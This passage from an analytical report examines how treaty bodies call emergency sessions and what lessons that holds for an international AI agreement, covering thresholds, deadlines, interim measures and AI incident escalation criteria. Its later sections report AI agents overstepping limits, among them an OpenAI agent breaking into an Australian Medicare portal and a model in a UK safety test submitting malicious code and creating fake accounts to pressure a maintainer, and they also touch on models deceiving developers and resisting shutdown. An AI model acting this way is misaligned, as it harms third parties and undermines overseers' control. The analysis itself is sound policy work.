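| 192 | 64 | 97 | 128 |
| 47 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The request for the OPCW's special session in June 2018 needed 64 supporters. The Chemical Weapons Convention has since reached 193 parties, according to an OPCW paper reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), so the next request would need 65.

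In a large treaty, a regional bloc may be too small to reach the threshold alone. The climate convention has 198 parties, so a request needs the support of 66. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose members are especially threatened by rising seas, has 39 members, and the African Group has 54. Together they could easily call a session, even though a few countries belong to both. A bloc that wants to prevent a session doesn't have to vote against it, because not answering the secretariat has the same effect as refusing.

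Reaching the threshold doesn't mean opponents will negotiate. Under the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a third of the parties can force a conference to consider an amendment, according to the text held by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016). A United Nations paper says non-aligned parties, impatient with slow progress in Geneva, proposed turning the treaty into a ban on all tests. They gathered enough support, and the conference met in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the change and could each veto it, so the conference adopted no amendment.

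Attendance rules can create another threshold. The ozone treaties require two thirds of the parties to be present before a meeting can open. With 198 parties, 66 can call a meeting, but 67 can stop it by staying away. The IAEA's Board needs 24 of its 35 members, so any 12 could block a meeting that a single governor had called. Boycotts did not stop the sessions on Chernobyl, Syria or Ukraine, perhaps because a government that stays away cannot answer the charges. But drafters who want to guarantee a meeting to any single state that asks for one should check the attendance rule as well as the convening rule.

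These fractions have different effects in a small agreement. In a treaty between only the United States and China, a one-third rule would let either government call a meeting alone, while a majority rule would require both to request it. Any other fraction would have one of these two effects. A two-thirds attendance rule would also let either government block a meeting by not attending.

Now suppose that eight other countries join. If a third of the ten members must ask for a session, the threshold is four, so the United States and China could not call one without two others. The other eight could call one even if both powers objected. Under a two-thirds rule, the two powers would need only two allies to block any request. Such rules count each government equally, regardless of where the AI is.

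Letting any single party call a session avoids this problem because the rule works the same way with two parties or 200. It provides no filter against frivolous requests, but in a two-party treaty, requiring a second party's support would give that party a veto.

### Time on paper and time in practice

The next table separates the days governments took to request a session from the days it then took to open. The event is the Douma attack on 7 April 2018 for the OPCW and the discovery of the crop pest for Cuba. The table leaves out the nuclear safety meeting held 17 months after Fukushima because the parties chose its date themselves, without a request.

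| Session | Days from event to request | Days from request to opening | Written limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly on Ukraine, 2022 | 3 | 1 | 24 hours |
| IAEA Board on strikes on Iran, 2025 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Human Rights Council on Iran, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 5 working days |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 2007 | No single event | 15 | 15 days |
| General Assembly on East Jerusalem, 1997 | No single event | 24 | 30 days to gather a majority, then 24 hours |
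| OPCW Conference on chemical attacks, 2018 | 52 | 28 | 30 days |
| Biological weapons, Cuba's request, 1997 | 194 | 56 | 60 days |
| Biological weapons, Russia's request, 2022 | No single event | 58 | 60 days |
| IAEA General Conference after Chernobyl, 1986 | 48 | 103 | 90 days |

In four of the six cases with a datable event, more time passed between the event and the request for a session than between the request and the session's opening. A convening deadline does not shorten the first interval. The length of that interval also depends on which event is used as the starting point. Britain's request to the OPCW came 52 days after the Douma attack but 86 days after the Salisbury poisoning.

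Governments seem to treat the written limits more as schedules than as upper bounds. They used all 15 days in 2007, 28 of 30 in 2018, and 56 and 58 of the 60 allowed for biological weapons meetings. After Chernobyl they exceeded the limit. The drafters may have estimated correctly how long preparation takes, but more probably officials plan backwards from the last permitted day. The 2007 conventional forces conference, with 30 parties, was easier to arrange than a biological weapons meeting, but hardly four times easier, which is the difference between their limits. If governments want an AI session to open within ten days of a request, they should write that limit into the agreement, because they are unlikely to meet much sooner than it requires.

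### Do lower thresholds bring faster or more frequent sessions?

A lower threshold for calling a session does not come with a shorter deadline for opening it. The 24-hour limit applies to the General Assembly, where members need a majority to call a session, while the Biological Weapons Convention lets one party call a meeting but allows 60 days to open it. In practice, a lower threshold doesn't mean a faster session either. Cuba could call a meeting alone, but it waited more than six months after finding the insects, partly because it tried other channels first.

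How often these sessions are held varies just as much. The Human Rights Council, where 16 states (about a third of the members) can call a special session, has held 39 in about 20 years, or nearly two a year. The OPCW's Conference also requires a third of its members, but it held only four special sessions in its first 21 years, not counting treaty reviews. Any one party to the Biological Weapons Convention can ask for a meeting, but parties used this right only twice in 42 years. Global Issues' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* (2023) counts eleven emergency sessions in 73 years, not including the times the Assembly resumed an earlier one.

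What a session can discuss and decide probably matters more than the fraction of states that must request it. The Human Rights Council can take up almost any crisis and pass a resolution by majority vote, while a meeting on biological weapons covers one narrow subject and reaches conclusions only by consensus. The absolute number of supporters needed may matter too, since a diplomat can telephone 16 missions in Geneva in an afternoon but would need longer to win over 64 governments.

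These cases are too few to settle the question. Four treaties with four different thresholds would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. A count of sessions leaves out requests that failed to gather support and requests that governments never made because they expected them to fail. Drafters may also choose a low threshold where they expect few requests.

The General Assembly offers a fairer comparison because it can receive a request by two routes. The session on Ukraine, which the Security Council called, took 23 days less to open than the one on East Jerusalem, which needed the support of a majority of UN members. This suggests that asking fewer governments saves time, though a full-scale invasion was also likely to bring a quicker response than a dispute over settlement building.

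## What a session can decide at once, and what must wait for ratification

A session's value in an emergency depends partly on what kinds of decisions the treaty lets it make. The General Assembly's session on Ukraine opened the day after the request, but delegates could only recommend that Russia withdraw. Other bodies meet more slowly but can bind every party, and some sessions adopt treaty changes that have no legal effect for years.

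### Six kinds of output

The table starts with the output that has the least legal force and ends with the one that can change the most.

| Output | Who is bound | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nobody | At once | Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, 2015 |
| Recommendation | Nobody | At once | General Assembly's demand that Russia withdraw, 2022 |
| Agreed interpretation | All parties, through the existing text | At once | Biological weapons parties' 1991 reading of their ban |
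| Decision under existing powers | Whichever parties the treaty specifies | Hours to months | OPCW Council's plan for Syria, 2013 |
| Change that binds unless a party objects | Every party that does not object in time | Often a year or more | Health Regulations amendments, 2024 |
| Amendment | Usually only the parties that ratify it | Often years | Aviation amendment, 1984 |

Even a binding decision can take effect at once if the state it binds has already consented. That is how the OPCW's Executive Council was able to give Syria binding deadlines overnight. An amendment takes longer because governments consent to it one at a time after it is adopted.

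Governments are cautious about consenting to amendments in advance. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) surveyed 491 procedures in environmental agreements and found that most give every party a veto over adopting an amendment. Looser procedures often let a reluctant minority opt out, which leaves parties to the same treaty with different obligations. For example, of the 20 substances that governments had added to a 2001 convention on persistent pollutants, China had accepted 11, India eight and Australia none.

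### Rules that limit a session once it has opened

A notice period can apply to a proposal as well as to a meeting. Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat must circulate a proposal to tighten the limits on a chemical six months before the vote. If enough parties immediately supported a request for an extraordinary meeting, it could open after about two months, but delegates would have to wait another four months to vote on a new limit. Delegates can usually suspend their own rules of procedure, as the IAEA's did in 1986, but not a notice period that is in the treaty itself.

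Agenda limits can matter just as much. The IAEA's and the OPCW's conferences, for example, require a two-thirds vote to add an urgent item. Suppose an AI agreement had a similar rule, and governments called a session because one company's agent had escaped from a test. If they learned on the first day that another company had secretly trained a far more capable model, 34 of 100 voting delegations could keep that discovery off the agenda.

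Attendance and voting rules can also combine to let a minority of parties carry a vote. The ozone treaties have 198 parties, and 132 must be present. If exactly 132 attend and all vote, a two-thirds majority is 88 votes, or 44 per cent of the parties.

### When a decision changes what a treaty means

Delegates can sometimes achieve a good deal by agreeing on what the treaty's text already means, without changing it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account the parties' later agreements about its meaning. The International Law Commission (2014), a UN body of legal experts, examined when a conference decision counts as such an agreement.

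Its draft conclusions require a common understanding that the parties know about and accept. The understanding need not itself be legally binding or take any particular form. The legal office of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, thought even a decision in a meeting's summary records could be enough.

In 1991, for example, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that its ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. Crop damage could therefore count as grounds for Cuba's complaint six years later, though the agreement did not settle whether an insect was a biological agent. The parties to the convention on dumping waste at sea resolved that it was the right treaty to cover burying radioactive waste under the seabed from ships. According to one description quoted by the Commission, this "effectively" expanded the definition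 of dumping.

The main limit on agreed interpretations is disagreement, since the parties cannot have a common understanding while their positions conflict. The International Court of Justice said similarly in a 2014 whaling case that non-binding resolutions may be relevant to a treaty's interpretation if governments adopted them by consensus or unanimously. The OPCW's 2018 decision on naming perpetrators passed on a divided vote, so it can hardly count as an agreed interpretation.

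Silence can amount to acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction, so a government that dislikes a proposed reading should object openly. In an AI agreement, being able to object would give every party something close to a veto over interpretation. If the agreement banned "autonomous cyber weapons", a session could decide without objection that the term covered a general-purpose model able to break into networks unaided, and that reading would count immediately. If the United States or China objected, the reading would be only a majority opinion.

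The Commission finished its work in 2018. The UN General Assembly took note of its final conclusions in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) and brought them to the attention of states and others who interpret treaties.

### The aviation amendment of 1984

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, met in extraordinary session two weeks later. ICAO's full assembly then held an extraordinary session from 24 April to 10 May 1984, according to the agency's *Assembly archive*.

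On the last day the delegates unanimously adopted an amendment to the 1944 convention on civil aviation (*Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1984). Under the new Article 3 bis, states "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight" (*Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1984, printed in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series). The article also confirms that a state may order an intruding aircraft to land, and it requires governments to punish pilots who disobey.

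Governments agreed on the amendment's text about eight months after the attack. The amendment needed 102 ratifications, about two-thirds of the membership, and would bind only the states that ratified it. It took effect more than 14 years later, on 1 October 1998, and now has 164 parties, according to ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*.

Nobody had voted against the text, so opposition probably doesn't explain the delay. Barbados ratified within seven months, Belarus after 12 years, and Albania only in 2016. Governments may put more pressing business ahead of a treaty change that costs little and has no opponents.

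Article 3 bis was useful even before it took effect. In February 1996 the Cuban air force shot down two civil aircraft. That July the Security Council condemned such attacks as contrary to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and cited Article 3 bis as a written statement of that law. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *By 13-0-2 Vote, Resolution 1067 (1996) Says States Must Bar Use of* (1996).

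This was possible partly because the delegates of 1984 had worded the ban as a principle that states already recognised. The same approach could help with an AI rule that most governments think they already accept, such as a ban on deliberately attacking hospitals with AI agents. It would not work for a numerical limit on training, because no existing custom sets one. The duty to punish disobedient pilots was also new, so it had to wait for ratification.

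### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without ratification, through a decision called an adjustment. Under the protocol's text, quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, adjustments become "binding on all Parties" six months after the official notice goes out, unless the decision sets another date. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which must be ratified.

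The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took more than two years to take effect, and then only for the countries that had ratified it. Later adjustments took about as long as those of 1990. Those of 7 December 1995 took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, with the possible exception of one on a separate chemical, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

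Governments accepted this loss of control on several conditions. The parties must base an adjustment on a scientific and technical assessment, and they must try to reach consensus before they vote. If they vote, two-thirds of those voting must support the adjustment. Originally, the supporters also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. According to the text held by UNEP, an amendment replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

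Suppose that 150 developing countries vote for an adjustment and 48 richer ones vote against it. The adjustment has three-quarters of the votes but fails because it lacks a majority among the richer countries. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to handle the imbalance between the few countries that host leading developers and the many that do not. The rule could require a majority in each group, or it could require the supporters to account for a minimum share of the world's AI computing power.

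The adjustment procedure is slow for an emergency power, though. A new limit normally takes at least a year, because it requires six months' notice before the vote and takes effect six months after the official notification. Drafters could copy the arrangement by which governments consent once, on joining, to later changes in a defined set of numbers, but with much shorter waiting periods.

### The shipping session that stopped before its vote

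The IMO has a quicker way to amend its treaties than ratification. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. Bélanger and Morin report that IMO members have amended their 1974 convention on safety at sea 58 times. Tacit acceptance is one reason they have been able to amend it so often.

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a standard for cleaner marine fuel with a price on emissions. The committee met in extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025 to consider adopting it as an amendment to the treaty on pollution from ships. The session ended without a vote on the framework, and IMO (2025) announced that the committee had adjourned for a year. According to a trade news item, *IMO* (2025), Saudi Arabia reportedly proposed the adjournment, and it passed by 57 votes to 49.

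Adopting the framework required two-thirds of the parties voting, while postponing it required only a simple majority. The adjournment may still have prevented the framework's defeat, because 49 supporters would have been far short of two-thirds of 106. Some of the 57 parties that voted to postpone might have voted for the framework if forced to choose, but nobody can tell how many.

The delegates also left open how the amendment would take effect. LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary*, from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, describes the two options. Under explicit acceptance, two-thirds of the parties, together holding half the world's shipping tonnage, would have to formally accept the amendment. Under tacit acceptance, it would take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage, objected.

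Suppose, leaving tonnage aside, that a treaty has 108 parties, of which 60 accept an amendment in writing, ten object and 38 never reply. The amendment fails under explicit acceptance, which requires 72 acceptances, but takes effect under tacit acceptance, where blocking it requires 36 objections. The aviation amendment, which nobody had opposed, would probably have taken effect years earlier under tacit acceptance.

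The extra year did not produce agreement on shipping. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework survived talks in early September 2026 largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. A working group in late November ended without a common text (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). Several delegations argued there that the pollution treaty could not cover compulsory payments, an objection to the committee's powers much like Russia's at the OPCW.

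Governments had set aside 4 December for the resumed extraordinary session, but on 30 November the regular committee extended its own meeting to take over that day, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The extraordinary session therefore never reconvened. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries had backed the framework's core design but a handful had prevented progress.

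The regular committee instead approved an outline for a new legal text. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that governments will negotiate that text in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying forcing a vote could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules afterwards.

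The outline is also weaker than the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it initially sets one level of emissions targets instead of two. It also lets companies meet their targets by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund as the framework would have required. Tonga feared that the outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session.

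Dominguez has a point, since shipping rules need the cooperation of the countries that register and inspect ships. But delay favors the side that prefers the existing situation. Opponents of the framework gained at least two years without having to defeat it in a vote. For an AI emergency, drafters could require the same majority to adjourn a session as to adopt a decision, or let a temporary limit apply while governments negotiate.

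### Acting first and asking within 30 days

A temporary limit of that kind is an interim measure, a decision that takes effect at once and lapses unless confirmed. The most detailed proposal for using one in AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty.

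An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. The draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), slightly less than near-leading models used in 2025. Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

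Under Article III, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and any member could veto approval.

The argument for this power is that AI methods can improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year, but that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold. If a new method did the same, a model trained with 1.4 × 10^23 operations could match one that previously needed 10^24. The old limit would then allow models with about seven times the effective computing its drafters intended. The Director-General could lower the limit that day, before any government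 had asked for a meeting.

The technical body could also pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. In both cases, officials could stop the most urgent danger first, and governments would then meet to decide whether to keep the restriction. A week's delay in holding that meeting would therefore do less harm.

The deadlines in the draft's dispute and inspection articles are short, but they do not cover every step.

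| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Accused government acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
| Accused government explains itself | 5 days |
| Executive Council considers the complaint | None |
| Executive Council agrees on a challenge inspection | None |
| Inspected country grants access | 24 hours after the Council's call |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues suggest that even five may be too long. They want the process to be fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking "protective actions", which under the draft could include sabotage or air strikes on a data centre. The lack of deadlines for the Council is therefore a serious gap, because a government that believed a rival was days from completing a dangerous model might not wait for the Council to rule.

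The Council's consensus rule is a bigger weakness, because either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead by default.

### Consent and concentrated power

Under the draft, most states would give up far more control than they do under the Montreal Protocol. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council's members agree, without ratification or a vote by the other parties. Those parties may suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore them. A dissatisfied state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it can still face protective actions after it leaves. A right to leave on those terms is weak evidence that the states that stay still consent.

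Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects where power over AI already lies, and that a small Council can respond quickly. The Council could also admit new members and invite other governments into its discussions. Their argument explains why the United States and China would insist on a veto, but not why everyone else should have no vote on permanent changes, for which speed matters less. The Director-General's 30-day power could cover the emergency, and lasting changes could then need separate majorities like those used under the Montreal Protocol.

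Concentrating power in one official raises a different problem, because a Director-General could outlaw research worldwide that had been lawful the day before, and would personally judge whether the security risk justified it. The draft's safeguards are the 30-day limit, the Council's veto and the short list of things the Director-General may change. The Council can also recall the Director-General, although this seems to require both powers to agree.

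Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could help an authoritarian government, but argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply will persuade readers who already think that superintelligence is close and that only a ban can contain it. Others can reasonably ask for tighter drafting, however serious they think the danger is. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue an expired measure on day 31, and WHO has kept renewing its temporary polio recommendations for years past their limit. The draft also does not restrict the Director-General to tightening limits, so he or she could in principle loosen one.

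The power may also be too weak. Either member of the Council could end a measure aimed at its own companies by withholding approval until day 30. It might not have to wait, because another clause gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and doesn't exempt emergency ones. By contrast, emergency measures under the oil-sharing agreement stay in force unless overturned.

A stronger default would protect better against obstruction, but the two powers would be less likely to accept it. Bélanger and Morin found that environmental treaties whose members differ greatly in power are less likely to provide for amendments, and that any amendment procedures they do include protect each state's control more closely. Both powers might accept, as a compromise, a guaranteed thirty-day pause with no early veto. A mistaken pause would delay a developer by up to a month, a serious setback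 in a fast-moving industry but a recoverable one. If governments wrongly let a training run continue, they might be unable to retrieve every copy of the finished model.

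## AI incidents as triggers

An emergency measure is useful only if governments have agreed which events justify it. They agreed on a 7 per cent shortfall for oil, but they have no comparable figure for AI and no shared definition of an AI incident. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed this gap in London. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, they thought narrow definitions leave out near misses and early warnings, while broad ones produce too many reports.

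In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a way to sort incidents. They reviewed Californian and European AI rules and the reporting systems of other industries, considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An assessor works through the eight in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if governments should respond together, "alert" if other countries should get information or help, and "discard" if the incident doesn't need an international response.

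### The eight gates

| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | No: discard |
| 2 | Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes no field |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Yes: escalate |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Yes: assess them together |
| 5 | Is the harm at Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
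| 6 | Has harm crossed borders, or does stopping it require action abroad? | Yes: escalate |
| 7 | Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems may share? | Yes: alert; no: discard |

An incident passes gate 1 even if the evidence of AI involvement is weak, and investigators keep working on the cause. The assessor doesn't ask whether anybody acted deliberately, because that is rarely clear in the first days.

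Gate 3 works much like WHO's always-notify list, except that it leads to an international response rather than just a report. The three events are an AI giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights when nobody has confirmed that the copies are contained, and a developer being unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down its own system. Gomez and colleagues argue that the response cannot wait for proof of harm because there is little time to act, the damage could be permanent, and no single organisation sees both the danger and the harm. For example, a company whose model is stolen knows about the theft but may never learn what the thief does with the copy.

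At gate 4, the assessor looks for related incidents within about 30 days if they share a technical component, 60 if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 if different models have misbehaved in the same way. At gate 5, the assessor then considers the combined harm from all the incidents.

Gate 6 has a middle result, an alert, which the assessor issues if harm is still spreading across borders but each country can contain it alone and undo the damage. Gate 7 covers incidents that have stopped spreading. The assessor checks whether anyone can halt the process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state and repair the effects on society. Early answers will be uncertain, and downgrading an incident too soon could lose the only chance to act, so the assessor starts from the worst case that fits the first reports and revises it later.

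### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then tried the framework on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | A serious attack with a documented AI role |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Large combined harm across borders |
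| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence runs an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | A linked, cross-border pattern |
| A Russian network plants false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Cross-border harm that is hard to reverse |
| A platform for AI agents exposes about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | A near miss, since researchers found it first |
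| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm that other agents could probably repeat |
| Indian police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI does not tell police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard | AI might have given a warning but did not cause the attack |

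Two of the discarded cases seem to conflict with the framework's rules. The military case failed gate 2, although that gate excludes no field. It would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that such cases might need a way to be referred elsewhere. The ricin case should have stayed open under gate 1, because nobody knew whether the accused had used AI.

The paper also gives two explanations for the Grok result. In one passage, the combined harm of images made at up to 6,700 an hour was enough to pass gate 5. In another, neither this case nor the psychological harm case reached Level 4 in any category, and both escalated at gate 6. On the second explanation, the severity scale hardly works for psychological harm, as the paper concludes.

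The researchers applied the framework to ten incidents that they chose and judged themselves, so the results cannot show how often it would be wrong. The exercise is more useful for finding where a rule that looks clear on paper is hard to apply.

### Four faults in existing rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". They are the theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

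The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's medical advice led to 40 deaths, that would meet the European definition but not California's catastrophic threshold.

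Most of these categories require confirmed harm. This keeps out speculative reports, but a California developer that discovers its best model has been stolen has no critical safety incident to report under the theft category until someone is hurt. The injury may occur months later in another country, with no visible link to the theft. Only the category on deceiving developers clearly applies before harm occurs.

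Judging incidents one at a time can miss large combined harm. Ten linked attacks that each destroyed $200 million of property would cause $2 billion in damage, though none would reach California's damage threshold. The European Act mentions patterns but gives no method for finding them. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks to add up related computer failures over six months.

Some definitions also can't be tested quickly. An engineer watching an AI agent misbehave can't decide on the spot whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance and practising with them on real cases.

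The fourth fault is to treat a continuing harm as an event. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis or suicidal thinking. This harm has no start date and crosses borders every day, so under gate 6 it would justify a permanent emergency. The proposed remedy is to agree on a normal rate and respond when it rises, as banks already do with fraud. If governments set the limit at one and a half times the current rate, and the number of users stayed the same, a rise to 750,000 affected people would count as an incident. The existing 500,000 cases are also serious, but governments could address them at a scheduled meeting.

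### From a company's report to a meeting of states

A domestic reporting rule has largely served its purpose once a company's report reaches a regulator, which may be able to demand more information or impose a fine. A treaty trigger also requires the regulator's government to pass the report on, somebody to decide whether it meets the agreed test, and a named body to meet by a deadline. Drafters would have to spell out each of these steps, since the word "escalate" does not specify them.

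The parties also need a shared test of causation. SB 53's test is whether AI "materially" contributed to a catastrophic harm, while the European Act also counts indirect causes. If each party kept its own test, two governments with the same facts could disagree about whether anyone had to report an incident.

A treaty trigger should also cover some incidents that happen in only one country, because a fault in a widely used model exists wherever people use it. Governments need to know beforehand which countries could not cope with an incident alone. WHO's members report every year on 15 capacities for handling outbreaks. Countries publish no equivalent for AI, so in an emergency officials would have to guess which ones need help.

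### Four events of 2026

| Event | When it happened | When somebody detected it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australian agency, 10 September; public, 23 September |
| AI model attacks a real software project during a British test | July | By October | Investigation published in October |
| Two critical flaws in PHP | No single date | Before 21 October | 21 October, with some leaks earlier |
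| Technology outages in the United States | 11 to 17 November | At once | At once |

#### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. The model lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products (Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026)).

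OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), had published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

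Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But the same agents may have reached three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). OpenAI later admitted that it should have done more to notify Australia promptly (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

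On these facts, the breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, since nobody died or was injured and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. Under the eight gates, it would probably have triggered an alert as a near miss. It might have been escalated if assessed together with the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later, because OpenAI's agents had by then harmed organisations in more than one country, but no government could have connected the two incidents in July.

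#### A test, two software flaws and a week of outages

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that its target was a real, unrelated person.

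This was a near miss worth sharing, because other testers could make the same mistake and other models might behave the same way. It would not fit California's fourth category, since the model was deceiving a stranger rather than its developer. A duty to report such cases would have to protect the organisations that report them, or they might test less.

The PHP case was a different kind of near miss. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell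 exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

AI helped the defenders in this case, and it had not created the flaws. The danger was that attackers could use similar models to find or exploit the flaws before website owners installed the fixes. Reporting the flaws to every government before a fix existed would have made a leak more likely, so such early warnings should probably go to a few technical staff. A meeting of diplomats could have done little to help website owners update their software.

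In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. If a treaty had obliged governments to meet after several simultaneous failures of critical infrastructure, these outages would probably have caused a false alarm.

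AI may still have contributed indirectly. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. A faulty software update could therefore count as an AI incident under a definition that includes indirect causes. This is a good reason to make the causal test for calling a meeting narrower than the test for reporting an incident.

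People noticed the outages immediately, but the Medicare breach stayed hidden for weeks. A trigger based on visible disruption would have responded to the outages when it should have responded to the breach.

### When a company holds the facts

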